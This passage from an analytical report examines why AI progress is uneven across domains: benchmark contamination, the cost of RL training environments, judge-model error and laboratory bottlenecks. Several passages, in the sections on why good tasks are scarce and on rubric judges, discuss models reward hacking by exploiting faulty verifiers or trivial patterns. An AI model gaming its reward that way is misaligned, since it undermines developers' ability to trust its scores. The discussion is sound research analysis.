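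Scores on the corrected problems alone can be compared only over a short period. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Rising from 83.0% to 97.6% means solving about six more problems. If scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability increases, that rise takes as much extra ability as going from 26% to 74%, though near the top a few ambiguous or lucky answers make this estimate very uncertain.

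The software around a model, called its harness, can also create jumps. Tan and colleagues report that the best standardised score on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks, was 59.1%, while scores from developers' own harnesses were 15 to 30 points higher. A leaderboard that switched from standardised scores to developers' scores would immediately show a year's worth of apparent progress. Missing models can also make progress look faster. METR found that one set of contest-mathematics scores gave a faster trend than another, probably because the first set lacked models from early 2024.

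There is also evidence of contamination in programming tests. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can often name the file that contains a SWE-bench bug after reading only the bug report. They do this far more often for repositories in the benchmark than for others, which suggests that they memorized those repositories during training.

### Work that is costly to check

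These problems are manageable in software and mathematics because those fields have many tests and results. For work that is slow or expensive to check, hardly any series of results is long enough to estimate a rate of progress.

Robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks, according to the 2026 AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University cited by Margondai and colleagues. Tan and colleagues list a best score of 12.8% on the real-world part of a benchmark called RoboDojo. Both figures are low, but they come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't show how fast robots are improving. That would require earlier results from the same test.

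The record for laboratory biology has the same gap. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers chemistry and biology as well as cybersecurity. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts using AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. AISI tested this in a real laboratory, so the result doesn't rest only on a model's assessment of the plans. But it compares people with and without AI at one time, and writing a feasible plan is easier than carrying it out.

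Scores for writing laboratory plans also depend heavily on the test. Tan and colleagues list 59.2% for Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark of reasoning about protocols, which graders score against a rubric. They list less than 15% for leading models on a benchmark that requires them to write a protocol. This second benchmark is scored by an automatic comparison of texts, which can penalise a sound protocol for being worded differently. The difference in scores may therefore reflect the scoring methods as much as the models' ability in biology.

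Professional work provides the best evidence that progress needn't be slow where results are expensive to check. OpenAI's GDPval contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a report or preparing a spreadsheet. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. Margondai and colleagues report that the best model of 2025 did at least as well as the expert on just under half of the tasks, and that performance had roughly tripled since the 2024 generation. They trust the upward trend more than the success rate itself, because OpenAI built the test and ran it on its own models, and the graders often disagreed. The tripling is also less impressive than it sounds, because the success rate started low.

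GDPval's tasks are self-contained, unlike much professional work. METR found that agents did worse on messier software tasks, and much worse when graders judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. METR doesn't know whether this performance gap stays constant as models improve. If it does, agents will reach the same performance on messy tasks as on clean ones, but later. If it grows, progress on benchmarks will increasingly overstate progress in real jobs.

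### Counting where systems improve themselves

A preprint by Tan and colleagues offers the most direct evidence on whether cheap verification matters. They surveyed 45 published systems that improve themselves in a loop. Such a system examines its own failures, changes its training data, surrounding software or weights, and starts the next round from the changed version. The team counted 55 loops across 22 domains and ranked each domain by how people check work in it:

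| How people check the work | Domains | Loops | Loops per domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests or exact answers | 9 | 41 | 4.6 |
| Simulation | 2 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Reproducing a published result | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Physical equipment | 3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Expert judgement | 6 | 1 | 0.2 |

Domains where checking is harder tend to have fewer loops, with a rank correlation of −0.75. Among the 17 domains with a comparable score, the correlation was still −0.67 with model ability held constant, which suggests that the pattern does not arise only because researchers build loops where models are already good. With difficulty of checking held constant, the correlation between model ability and the number of loops was 0.45, which could be chance. Models do well on examinations in economics, medicine, law, history and philosophy, yet the survey found only one loop in these fields, for a narrow legal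 task.

Five of the ability scores come from GPT-4o, released in 2024, while most of the others come from models released in 2026. The older scores don't undermine the result, because if current models scored 90% in all five domains, the first correlation would strengthen to −0.73 and the second would fall to 0.26.

A more serious problem is that the survey only included systems that reported a numerical result on a named benchmark. Such benchmarks are easiest to build in domains where results are easy to check, so some of the correlation may come from this requirement. Tan and colleagues also added four domains because newer systems had used them, and results in all four are easy to check. The correlation was about as strong before they were added, at −0.79, so the new domains didn't create it.

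The survey's main limitation is that it counts attempts at self-improvement and does not measure rates of progress. Nine self-improvement loops in software might together have produced less improvement than one good purchase of legal data. The survey is good evidence that researchers are drawn to build such loops in domains where results are easy to verify, but it is only indirect evidence that those domains advance faster.

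### Market value, text and attention

Developers might simply have advanced fastest where customers pay most, or where the work consists of text. Several of the series help to separate these explanations, although the labels in this table are rough judgements:

| Work | Cheap to check | Mostly text | High market value | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubling in months |
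| Contest mathematics | Yes | Yes | No | Doubling in about three months |
| Computer use | Yes | No | Yes | Low level, similar rate |
| Professional documents | No | Mostly | Yes | Roughly tripled in a generation |
| Driving (Tesla) | No | No | Yes | Doubling in about 20 months |

Market value alone is a poor explanation for why some domains improved faster than others. METR found one of the shortest doubling times in contest mathematics, which earns developers very little directly, while driving improved slowly despite being worth a great deal. Developers may value mathematics for other reasons, such as publicity or the hope that its lessons transfer to other domains, but those reasons are not market demand for the work itself.

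Text is a better explanation. It fits every row except computer use, where agents work largely from images and still improved at about the same rate as in software. Text may mainly affect how early a domain starts, and therefore its level. Cheap checking fits every row except professional documents. That exception is partial, because developers can have a second model grade documents against a rubric, which is much cheaper than paying a professional but less reliable. Five rows are too few to choose between text and cheap checking when the explanations overlap this much. Driving also uses different technology from the other domains, so its slow progress may have little to do with either.

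Research attention is the rival explanation that is hardest to separate from easy verification, because researchers prefer problems where they can measure success. The survey by Tan and colleagues suggests that attention has some effect of its own. Software engineering had nine loops and research-level mathematics only one, although a program can check the answers in both benchmarks. Engineering design had none, even though simulators can test a structure or a circuit.

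A perfect verifier also doesn't guarantee quick progress. According to METR, programs surpassed the best human players at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016, and at poker between 2017 and 2019. A computer can determine the winner instantly in all three games. But Go has far more possible positions than chess, and developers needed almost two decades of new methods and faster hardware before easily scored practice was enough to master it.

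## What custom environments cost and whether the cost is falling

The rules of Go provide an environment and a verifier for free, but somebody has to build both before a model can practise accounting. If building them is becoming much cheaper, developers could soon be able to close a gap in almost any domain shortly after noticing it. Otherwise, which domains advance will continue to depend on developers' budgets.

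### What developers pay

The best public prices come from the interviews that Barber and Denain published in January 2026:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000 |
| One especially complex software task | Up to $20,000, but rarely |
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract with one vendor | Often six or seven figures a quarter |

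The website price comes from Kourabi and Patel, who report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of such copies. At $20,000 each, 300 copies would cost $6 million. A developer can reuse a copy for later models and spread its price over many tasks. With 200 tasks, a $20,000 copy adds $100 to the cost of each, while a $300,000 copy adds $1,500, about as much as a task itself. *The data industry is still immature* repeats second-hand reports of more than $1 million per environment. A $1 million environment with 500 tasks would cost $2,000 per task, so these reports don't necessarily contradict the interviews.

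Two founders of environment companies independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights cost 4 to 5 times as much as a shared licence. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, from autumn 2026, gives a similar ratio. It also explains that vendors like to sell the same product repeatedly because another sale costs them almost nothing and an environment loses value as models improve. A vendor that grants exclusive rights gives up other sales. Inc. Russia reports that Halluminate, which builds finance environments, sells to four of the five large American developers of closed models. An exclusive price of 4 to 5 times the shared price is therefore roughly what a vendor could earn by selling to all five developers.

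Prices may be well above costs. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) puts Halluminate's annualised revenue in the middle of the eight-figure range. Inc. Russia puts it above $50 million and reports that the chief executive says the company is profitable. At $2,000 a task, $50 million would be 25,000 tasks a year. Nine people can't write that many, so the company must rely heavily on outside experts, charge more per task or sell the same tasks several times. If it mainly charges more or resells tasks, competition could push prices down without any improvement in how people build environments.

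### Spending on environments and on computing

Estimates of what developers spend on environments differ by more than a factor of ten. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts Anthropic's spending with coding and computer-use vendors at tens of millions of dollars a year, growing 3 to 5 times into 2026. Wing VC is a venture capital firm with an interest in this market. *The data industry is still immature* mentions hundreds of millions a year. In September 2025, Anthropic reportedly discussed spending $1 billion or more the following year, the highest of these figures. Anthropic may not have spent that much, and the total may cover more domains than Wing VC counted.

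Even $1 billion is small compared with Anthropic's spending on computing. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* puts its research and development computing at $4.1 billion in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on all computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year.

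| Anthropic's computing | Yearly rate | $1 billion as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development, 2025 | $4.1 billion | 24% |
| Training, research and internal use, first half of 2026 | At least $11.9 billion | At most 8% |
| All computing, including service to customers, third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $40 billion | About 2.5% |

If Anthropic actually spent $200 million on environments, each share would be a fifth as large. These figures also exclude the wages of Anthropic's own environment builders. OpenAI's computing budget is larger still. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* reports a commitment of about $50 billion for 2026, and Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for the part for research and development.

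Environments can be scarce even when they take up a small share of the budget. Greenblatt expects spending on them to be about a tenth of spending on computing for RL, because a company can quickly order more chips from an established industry but can't expand the production of good environments nearly as fast. One founder told Barber and Denain that only the difficulty of making enough good tasks kept the company from earning more.

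### How much computing a task uses

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that developers should pay far more per task because of the computing power each task will use. They multiply the tokens in one attempt by the price of a token and the number of attempts:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480

If a developer uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. The $15 was xAI's price for output from its Grok 4 model. Erdil and colleagues forecast the token count. In their experience, attempts at leading tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens in August 2025, and they assumed this would grow fivefold over the next year. At 100,000 tokens, using the task cost $96 per run, or $480 for five runs. They concluded that paying much less than $500 for a task was already inefficient, and that developers would pay a few thousand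 dollars within about a year.

Greenblatt's estimate is lower. He puts a long attempt at a hard software task at $0.10 to $1 and the total number of attempts at 100 to 1,000, which gives $10 to $1,000 per task. Mechanize's calculation uses 320 attempts (64 in each of five runs), well within his range, so the estimates differ because Mechanize puts the cost of each attempt at $7.50. Greenblatt expects many training tasks to be shorter, and he thinks a model's selling price could easily be three times the developer's computing cost.

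Anthropic's accounts suggest that the markup can be even larger. In the first half of 2026, the company took in $16.29 billion in revenue and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, or about $1 for every $6.80 of revenue. At that ratio, Mechanize's $2,400 would fall to about $350. But Tom's Hardware also quotes Anthropic as saying that customers want more computing power than it has. A company in that position loses sales when it uses chips for training, so the selling price is a better measure of what the training costs it. The lower figure applies only if the company could not have sold the computing power to someone else.

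### When a cheap task is expensive

Data and computing are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. Extra computing power achieves little if the tasks are faulty, and good tasks achieve little if the model hardly practises on them. Suppose a developer can buy cheap tasks for $100, half of which turn out to be usable, or careful tasks for $1,000, 90% of which are usable. It discovers the faults only after training:

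| Computing per task | Total cost per usable cheap task | Total cost per usable careful task |
|---|---|---|
| $350 | $900 | $1,500 |
| $1,025 | $2,250 | $2,250 |
| $2,400 | $5,000 | $3,800 |

With these invented failure rates, carefully built tasks are the better choice under Mechanize's estimate, and cheap ones are better under most of Greenblatt's range. A developer that can spot bad tasks after a few attempts wastes less computing, which makes cheap tasks more attractive. But a faulty task that nobody notices may teach the model bad habits, and the table doesn't include that damage.

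Erdil and colleagues compare using cheap tasks to putting cheap tires on a Ferrari. The comparison supports buying good tires, but even good tires cost a small fraction of what the car costs. Similarly, spending on tasks could grow in proportion to spending on computing and remain a tenth of the total. The argument also suits Mechanize's business, since the company predicts in its essay that suppliers with deep expertise will succeed, and ends by advertising jobs for engineers who want to build sophisticated environments.

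The prediction of a few thousand dollars per task was premature in January 2026, when tasks still usually cost no more than $2,000. Greenblatt agreed with the direction of the prediction but thought it overstated the cost of an average environment, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. He found very high spending more plausible for a few excellent environments than for typical ones.

### Why good tasks are scarce

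Barber and Denain's interviewees said resistance to reward hacking was the most important mark of an environment's quality, even though models had become better behaved over the previous year. Builders rarely get a verifier right the first time, so they have to train a model with it, look for undeserved high scores, fix the verifier and repeat many times.

Builders also have to match each task's difficulty to a particular model. If the model fails every time, the task may be too hard for now, or it may be impossible. To find out which, the builder can ask another expert to solve it without seeing the answer, which means paying for expert work twice.

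Copies of websites and applications can also be faulty. A researcher at an AI company complained to Barber and Denain that people often have a model generate a buggy website, and that much of what this produces is useless. ChinaTalk reports that rubrics may reward the wrong behaviour, and that some Chinese developers buy exactly what Anthropic and OpenAI have bought because the American companies have already paid to find out which products work. Buying proven products also saves computing, since attempts at tasks can take more than 70% of the time in RL.

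Finding experts is easier than managing them, according to one founder. Companies have to motivate contractors, check their qualifications and make sure they aren't handing the work to a language model. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, has built a platform for dealing with them, and requires most of them to use standard software. These measures reduce the overhead of each contract, although someone still has to read the tasks.

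A test that Halluminate published in August 2026 gives an idea of the work involved. It has 88 tasks modelled on private equity deals, and Inc. Russia reports that the best of seven leading models averaged 51%. In one task, the agent had to prepare changes to a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and the minutes of four meetings. The terms of the deal changed over time, so the agent had to find the latest instructions and change nothing else. Building such a task requires people to invent a long paper trail with no unintended contradictions. They also need a verifier that accepts every valid way to edit the contract.

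### Generating environments automatically

Automatic production of environments has gone furthest in coding. Kourabi and Patel describe the pipeline behind SWE-rebench, a collection of Python tasks. It starts with 450,000 pull requests from 30,000 repositories and keeps those that fixed a described problem, changed more than one file and included tests. A language model then reads each repository and writes instructions for installing it. Finally, the pipeline runs the tests before and after the original programmer's fix to confirm that they distinguish the faulty code from the repaired code.

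Only 21,336 tasks remain after filtering, or about one for every 21 pull requests. The low yield hardly matters because the pull requests are free and software does the filtering. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub for its V3.2 model. At the usual prices, those tasks would have cost $5 million to $49 million. SWE-smith adds more tasks by planting bugs in working code, for example by removing loops or asking a model to introduce subtle errors, and then checking that at least one test fails.

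The checks confirm that the original repair passes, but not that every passing repair is good. Reed's figure for SWE-bench is that maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass its tests, which suggests how large the remaining error can be. Automatic production also uses up the supply of work that programmers have already done. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers are acquiring failed startups just for their private code, which would make little sense if software could generate equally good repositories from scratch.

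Other domains have fewer materials of this kind. Even the synthetic environments in *Agent-World* and *Envs-FORGE* mainly involve work with software tools, where a program can check the result. Huang and colleagues found in 2025 that most methods for adjusting difficulty automatically still required verifiable tasks or human help. They also note that a language model can imitate a tool's responses at low cost but may respond in ways the real tool wouldn't. A saved copy of a real database is more faithful, and developers can query it without paying for each call to an outside service, but it can't cover everything that happens in a live system.

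Better models will make any given environment cheaper to build. ChinaTalk suggests that a developer who waits long enough could have GPT-6 Astra build an environment for making slides instead of buying one. But by then, that environment may be too easy to be useful for training a leading model. Halluminate's chief executive, Jerry Wu, told Inc. Russia that environments have to double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful, which multiplies their complexity by 2.8 to 4 each year. If cost rises in proportion to complexity, builders would have to cut the cost per unit of complexity by 65 to 75% a year just to keep the price of a useful environment constant. Wu's rate may be too high, since he benefits if customers believe they need constant replacements. Still, rising complexity can keep prices flat even while the tools for building environments improve quickly.

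### Models that judge against rubrics

Rubrics let developers train on slide decks or legal memos, which no simple test can score. Having a model apply them also saves expert time. If a person needed ten minutes to grade each of Mechanize's 320 attempts at a task, the grading would take 53 hours. Writing a rubric might take three hours, and the judging model could then use it for every attempt.

In January 2026, people still wrote most rubrics, according to Kourabi and Patel, though at least one company was trying to have models write them from reliable sources. Automatic rubrics would remove some of the remaining human work, but the judging model's mistakes would still matter, especially on hard tasks. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good attempts. The share of accepted attempts that are really good depends on how often it also accepts bad ones:

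| Attempts that are good | Good among accepted, if the judge passes 10% of bad attempts | Good among accepted, if it passes 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 10% | 51% | 91% |
| 2% | 16% | 66% |

A judge that looks reliable on moderately difficult tasks can therefore reward mostly bad work on tasks near the limit of a model's ability. Training may then make this worse, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts. Huang and colleagues report that most current models that score attempts are poorly calibrated and score some intermediate steps too high. Scoring each step also encourages reward hacking through trivial patterns and helps less in creative writing than in coding.

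Specialists wrote the problems in FrontierMath, and the answers were checkable, but in 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors that affected 42% of the problems. FrontierMath attracts a lot of scrutiny, so a rubric that nobody outside the vendor ever sees could easily have more errors.

### Records of real use

A company whose product is already in use can collect training data from people as they work. Kourabi and Patel say this data let Windsurf and Cursor, which sell coding tools, train competitive models without a large developer's resources. They think Google is even better placed because it owns Docs, Sheets and Maps and can see how hundreds of millions of people use them. They also think internal politics have slowed Google's use of this advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI have instead partnered with product companies, such as Benchling for biology and Shopify for shopping.

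Recorded work is cheaper and more realistic than invented work, but it doesn't always come with a score. A log may show that someone accepted a spreadsheet without showing whether its figures were right. The owners of popular services can also keep others out. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued Perplexity over a shopping agent, and Google has limited automated access to its products, which makes them harder to copy.

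Usage records are also a poor source of data for work that AI does badly, because people soon stop asking AI to do it. Coding tools attract many users, whose work can help improve the tools, while a laboratory assistant that gives bad advice may attract very few. Usage records could therefore make data cheaper mainly in domains that are already ahead.

### When the check needs a laboratory

Kourabi and Patel estimate that a biology experiment costs hundreds to thousands of dollars and takes hours, and many take days. This is an analysts' estimate, not a measurement, but even a cost near the low end would make ordinary RL extremely expensive. At $500 an experiment, testing 64 attempts would cost $32,000, compared with Mechanize's $480 for computing. A copy of a spreadsheet program can also check the next model's attempts at almost no cost, but a laboratory result describes only the experiment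 that produced it, so if a model proposes a different experiment, someone has to run it.

Laboratories also produce far fewer results than coding environments. The developer of the Kimi models can run more than 10,000 coding environments at once. If every attempt lasted 20 minutes, the limit in *VerlTool*, 10,000 environments would complete 720,000 attempts a day. The company Medra plans a biology laboratory with hundreds of robots. With 300 robots each completing an experiment every four hours, it would produce 1,800 results a day, or one for every 400 coding attempts.

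More robots can increase the number of experiments but can't make cells grow faster. In the simplest form of RL, the developer needs the results of one round of attempts before it can update the model and begin the next. Cheng, Huang and colleagues used 350 updates in one of their mathematics runs. The same number would take very different amounts of time elsewhere:

| Wait for each result | Time for 350 updates |
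|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 5 days |
| 4 hours | 58 days |
| 2 days | 1.9 years |
| 3 months | 88 years |

Developers can shorten training time by continuing to train while slow attempts finish. Kourabi and Patel cite a method that doubled the number of updates in a given time, which would reduce 88 years to 44. When results can take months, as in building a customer base, developers would instead have to score intermediate steps or train on old records.

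Science companies already use both kinds of shortcut. Periodic Labs plans to test ideas in increasingly accurate simulations before paying for experiments. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from 170,000 samples already in the Protein Data Bank. Pharmaceutical companies have large private collections of data that could be used in a similar way. Published papers are less reliable because they often disagree even about basic measurements, which is one reason Periodic Labs is building its own laboratory.

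Robotics has a similar problem, because recording an hour of household chores takes someone an hour of work. Software can sort the recordings and generate variations, but a simulated towel is useful only if it folds much like a real one.

### What automation leaves expensive

Automation is removing much of the work of copying applications, installing old code and producing variations on a task. It helps less with deciding what good work looks like and preventing models from exploiting the verifier, and least with obtaining results from the physical world. This affects the relative cost of domains as well as the total. Suppose that building a task costs $1,000 whether it involves a spreadsheet or a biology experiment, and that a developer runs 64 attempts:

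| Cost | Spreadsheet task | Biology task |
|---|---|---|
| Building the task | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Computing | $480 | $480 |
| Experiments at $500 each | None | $32,000 |
| Total | $1,480 | $33,480 |
| Total if building became free | $480 | $32,480 |

If building the environments cost nothing, the spreadsheet task would cost 68% less and the biology task 3% less. The biology task would then cost 68 times as much as the spreadsheet task, up from 23 times. Cheaper environments could therefore make progress more even among kinds of office work while leaving laboratory science further behind.

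The gap would be much smaller if a simulator could identify which attempts were worth testing in a real experiment. With four experiments instead of 64, the biology task would cost $2,480 if construction were free, about five times as much as the spreadsheet task. But building a simulator that accurate requires measurements that nobody has made yet in many areas of science.

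## Forecasts and tests that would separate the views

If developers have to pay for each domain separately, laboratory science should keep falling behind office work until somebody finances the missing measurements. If broad training carries over, laboratory science should begin to catch up sooner. Such forecasts are useful only if people write them down beforehand, in a form that could turn out wrong. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from around the start of 2025, contrasts two scenarios. In the slow one, reasoning models improve only at self-contained tasks with clear right answers. In the fast one, the same training methods also work for jobs such as drafting a marketing campaign. This is close to the disagreement about transfer, but several of the essay's indicators have no threshold. For example, two observers could easily disagree about whether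 a new model "consistently wows people".

### What each view predicts

| Observation | Domain-by-domain view | Steady-trend view | Broad-transfer view | What it can separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on unfamiliar, held-out tests | Lag behind general ability | No prediction | Keep up with general ability | Domain-by-domain from broad-transfer |
| Spread of residuals | Stays wide while developers buy different data | No prediction | Narrows as training becomes more varied | Domain-by-domain from broad-transfer |
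| A domain's progress after its environments arrive | Speeds up | May speed up | Speeds up | **Nothing** |
| Progress in similar domains without environments | Hardly changes | No prediction | Speeds up too | Domain-by-domain from broad-transfer |
| Overall pace after many good environments arrive | May exceed the trend | Stays on trend | May exceed the trend | Steady-trend from the others, **but not those two from each other** |
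| Strengths of developers with different priorities | Follow their purchases | No prediction | Follow their purchases at first, then even out | **Nothing at first** |
| Effort per unit of gain in each new domain | Stays high | Total effort keeps growing | Falls from one domain to the next | Domain-by-domain from broad-transfer |
| Speed where verifiers are costly | Slow until somebody pays for them | No prediction | Catches up after a delay | Domain-by-domain from broad-transfer, **but only after the delay** |

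The steady-trend view has so many empty cells because it covers only the overall pace of progress. This leaves two questions to test: how far training carries over to other tasks, and whether better environments push overall progress above its trend.

The most common kind of evidence is improvement in a domain the model was trained on, such as a vendor's report that a model got better at accounting after training on accounting tasks. That improvement is expected under all three views, so telling them apart requires measurements from domains that nobody trained for. The effort each new domain takes is also better measured in tasks or expert hours than in dollars, because cheaper construction would reduce the dollar cost even if nothing transferred between domains.

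### A secret benchmark, registered in advance

Burnham's proposed test with an unusual benchmark becomes more reliable if the organisers choose its domains at random. They could draw 20 kinds of work from an official list of occupations, which would prevent them from picking domains where models are known to fail. Practitioners would write 40 tasks for each domain, 800 in total, and keep them offline. Other practitioners would solve every task to confirm that it is possible. At the prices developers pay for training tasks, the set would cost between $160,000 and $1.6 million.

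Before testing any recent model, the organisers would publish their analysis plan, the list of models and a cryptographic hash of the tasks, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. They would also commit to publishing the result whatever it is. They would then proceed as follows:

1. Test older models on half of the tasks, with graders who don't know which model produced which answer.
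2. Use those scores to estimate the benchmark's difficulty and slope on the ECI scale.
3. Predict the scores of newer models from their ECI alone.
4. Test the newer models on the same tasks and compare the results with the predictions.

Suppose the benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, and a new model has an ECI of 160, ten points above its predecessor. If its ability in the 20 domains also rose by ten points, its score should rise from 50% to 73%. If none of that gain carried over to those domains, its score would stay at 50%.

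The domain-by-domain view should still predict some improvement in a domain without RL, because better pretraining helps everywhere. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt says he thinks that models' judgement improves mainly through pretraining or through RL in the domain concerned, and that pretraining advances two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. On that guess, a domain without RL would gain 3 to 5 of the ten points, bringing its score to 58 to 62%.

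The test could distinguish 62% from 73%, but only by a small margin. With 400 independent tasks, the standard error is about 2.4 points. Tasks in the same domain resemble one another, so their results may be correlated, and a correlation of 0.1 would raise the standard error to about 4 points.

Comparing models that share the same pretraining would isolate the effect of RL better. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), outsiders generally guess that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are continuations of one base model, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. Testing a model through its developer's servers also reveals the tasks to the developer. The organisers would need a contract that forbids the developer from keeping the tasks, and should save the unused half for the next generation of models.

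### Before and after a domain's environments arrive

A second design follows one domain as a developer begins to train for it. The researchers need three sets of tests, all finished before the environments arrive: one for the newly served domain, one for a similar domain without environments, and one for a distant domain without them. They test each of the developer's releases for about a year before and a year after, and convert the scores into index points. These numbers are invented:

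| Domain | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract review (newly served) | 150 | 164 | 14 |
| Insurance claims (similar, unserved) | 150 | 159 | 9 |
| Crop diseases (distant, unserved) | 150 | 155 | 5 |

Subtracting the distant domain's gain removes improvements that every domain shares. The environments then appear to have added 9 points in contract review and 4 in insurance claims, so a little under half of the benefit carried over to insurance claims. A researcher who compared contract review only with insurance claims would find an effect of 5 points, which is too low because the environments improved both domains.

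Very strong transfer would also raise the score for crop diseases, so subtracting that score would hide the transfer. A rival developer without the environments provides another comparison. Exclusive contracts help because they keep the environments from rivals and are dated. If the buyer's models gained 5 points in crop diseases while the rival's gained 2, the difference might come from transfer or from greater improvements in the buyer's pretraining.

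Developers may buy environments for a domain because their models have just started to succeed there, in which case progress would have accelerated anyway. A test therefore needs results from at least three releases before the purchase, as well as those after it, to show whether the domain was already improving faster than others.

A developer could remove this problem by choosing at random which domains get environments first. Suppose it plans to add environments for ten domains, five this year and five next year. There are 252 ways to choose the first five, so if the environments had no effect, the chance that those five would show the largest gains would be 1 in 252, or about 0.4%. The developer would lose something by delaying the other five, but it would learn which purchases are worth repeating.

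### Forecasting scores with and without data spending

The third test asks whether knowing what a developer bought improves a forecast. The simpler forecast uses the formula behind the ECI, where C is the model's general ability and D and α are the domain's difficulty and slope:

log-odds of success = α(C − D)

The rival forecast adds the developer's spending on the domain before the model's release, S, in thousands of dollars:

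log-odds of success = α(C − D) + β × ln(1 + S)

The researchers must calculate C without any scores from the domain they are forecasting. Otherwise, a model's success in chemistry would raise the estimate of general ability used to predict its chemistry scores. They fit both formulas to models released before a certain date, then use the formulas unchanged to forecast the scores of every model released in the following year. They convert the errors into index points and judge each formula by its average squared error.

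If including spending in the formula cut the typical error from 8 points to 6, the average squared error would fall from 64 to 36, or by 44%. This would favour the domain-by-domain view, because if training carried over well, most of the benefit of buying chemistry data would already appear in C, and S would add little. The researchers should decide in advance how large an improvement would count as support for that view.

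A second version of the forecast should replace past spending with next year's spending, which can't have improved today's scores. If next year's spending predicts those scores as well as past spending does, developers are probably choosing domains where their models already do well.

Developers don't publish S, which is the main obstacle to this test. They could give the figures to an auditor who runs the comparison and releases only the errors. Outsiders could use cruder signs of spending, such as vendors' advertisements for experts in a field, but random error in these measures would bias the estimate of β toward zero. If half of the variation in measured spending is random error, the estimate will be only about half the true value, so a small estimate wouldn't refute the domain-by-domain view.

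A fall in investment would make variation in spending much clearer. If developers had to stop buying data for some domains and those domains then stalled while others advanced, it would be hard to attribute the difference to the choice of benchmark.

### Confounders and the direction of their errors

Secrecy about training data affects every test, usually by making transfer look stronger than it is. A developer may have privately bought data for a domain that seems to have none, in which case researchers would credit broad training with gains that came from that data. Distillation has a similar effect because it narrows the gap between a company that bought data and its rivals.

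The choice of domains causes the opposite error. Developers prefer work that is valuable and easy to check, and progress there might be quick anyway. Suppose that without new environments, easy domains would gain 10 points a year and hard ones 4. If developers bought environments only for the easy domains, and the environments had no effect, a simple comparison would still suggest that they added 6 points a year.

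The two errors don't reliably cancel out, since nobody knows how large either is. Random assignment removes the second but not the first. A developer that picks domains at random still has to search its pretraining data for similar tasks, which outsiders can't do. Testers also have to keep the harness the same across releases, or improvements to it could look like a sudden effect of training.

### How past forecasts have done

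In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt argued that environments were "priced in" and expected METR's time horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years. He would have counted a time horizon of 8 hours by August 2025 as a leap. GPT-5 had reached a little over two hours at the time.

Greenblatt's prediction of steady progress has held on the ECI, but his forecast for software looks too low. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes on METR's newer tasks, a doubling every 170 days gives about 7.5 hours six months later. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. That implies a doubling about every three and a half months. But the estimate's 95% interval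 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes Greenblatt's figure of 7.5 hours.

Greenblatt concluded in spring 2026 that he had been too cautious. He had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025 and now expected it to be faster. His reasons included a large increase in computing power for training, probably mostly for pretraining, and better software for coordinating agents on very large tasks. The faster progress is therefore evidence against his forecast of the pace but little evidence about the role of training environments, and nobody has measured how much of it those environments caused.

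Cotra made a similar mistake. In January 2026, her median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was 40 hours. Within weeks, she thought more than 100 hours was likely, although METR might be unable to build tasks long enough to measure it.

The same limit makes it impossible for now to score Sourbut's forecast of slower growth, which gave no rate or date. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026) is slightly more definite, predicting that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable part of computing budgets. If the doubling time lengthened from 4 months to 6.6, as in the earlier illustration of Sourbut's model, time horizons would grow by a factor of 3.5 in a year instead of 8, a 2.3-fold difference. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12, so even a substantial slowdown could go undetected for a long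 time.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, made more forecasts that people can check. When its authors graded the first year, they found that their quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. The results varied greatly:

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| 80% time horizon in coding | Path in the original graph, which contained an error | 0.66 times the predicted pace |
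| 80% time horizon in coding | Central path of the underlying model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
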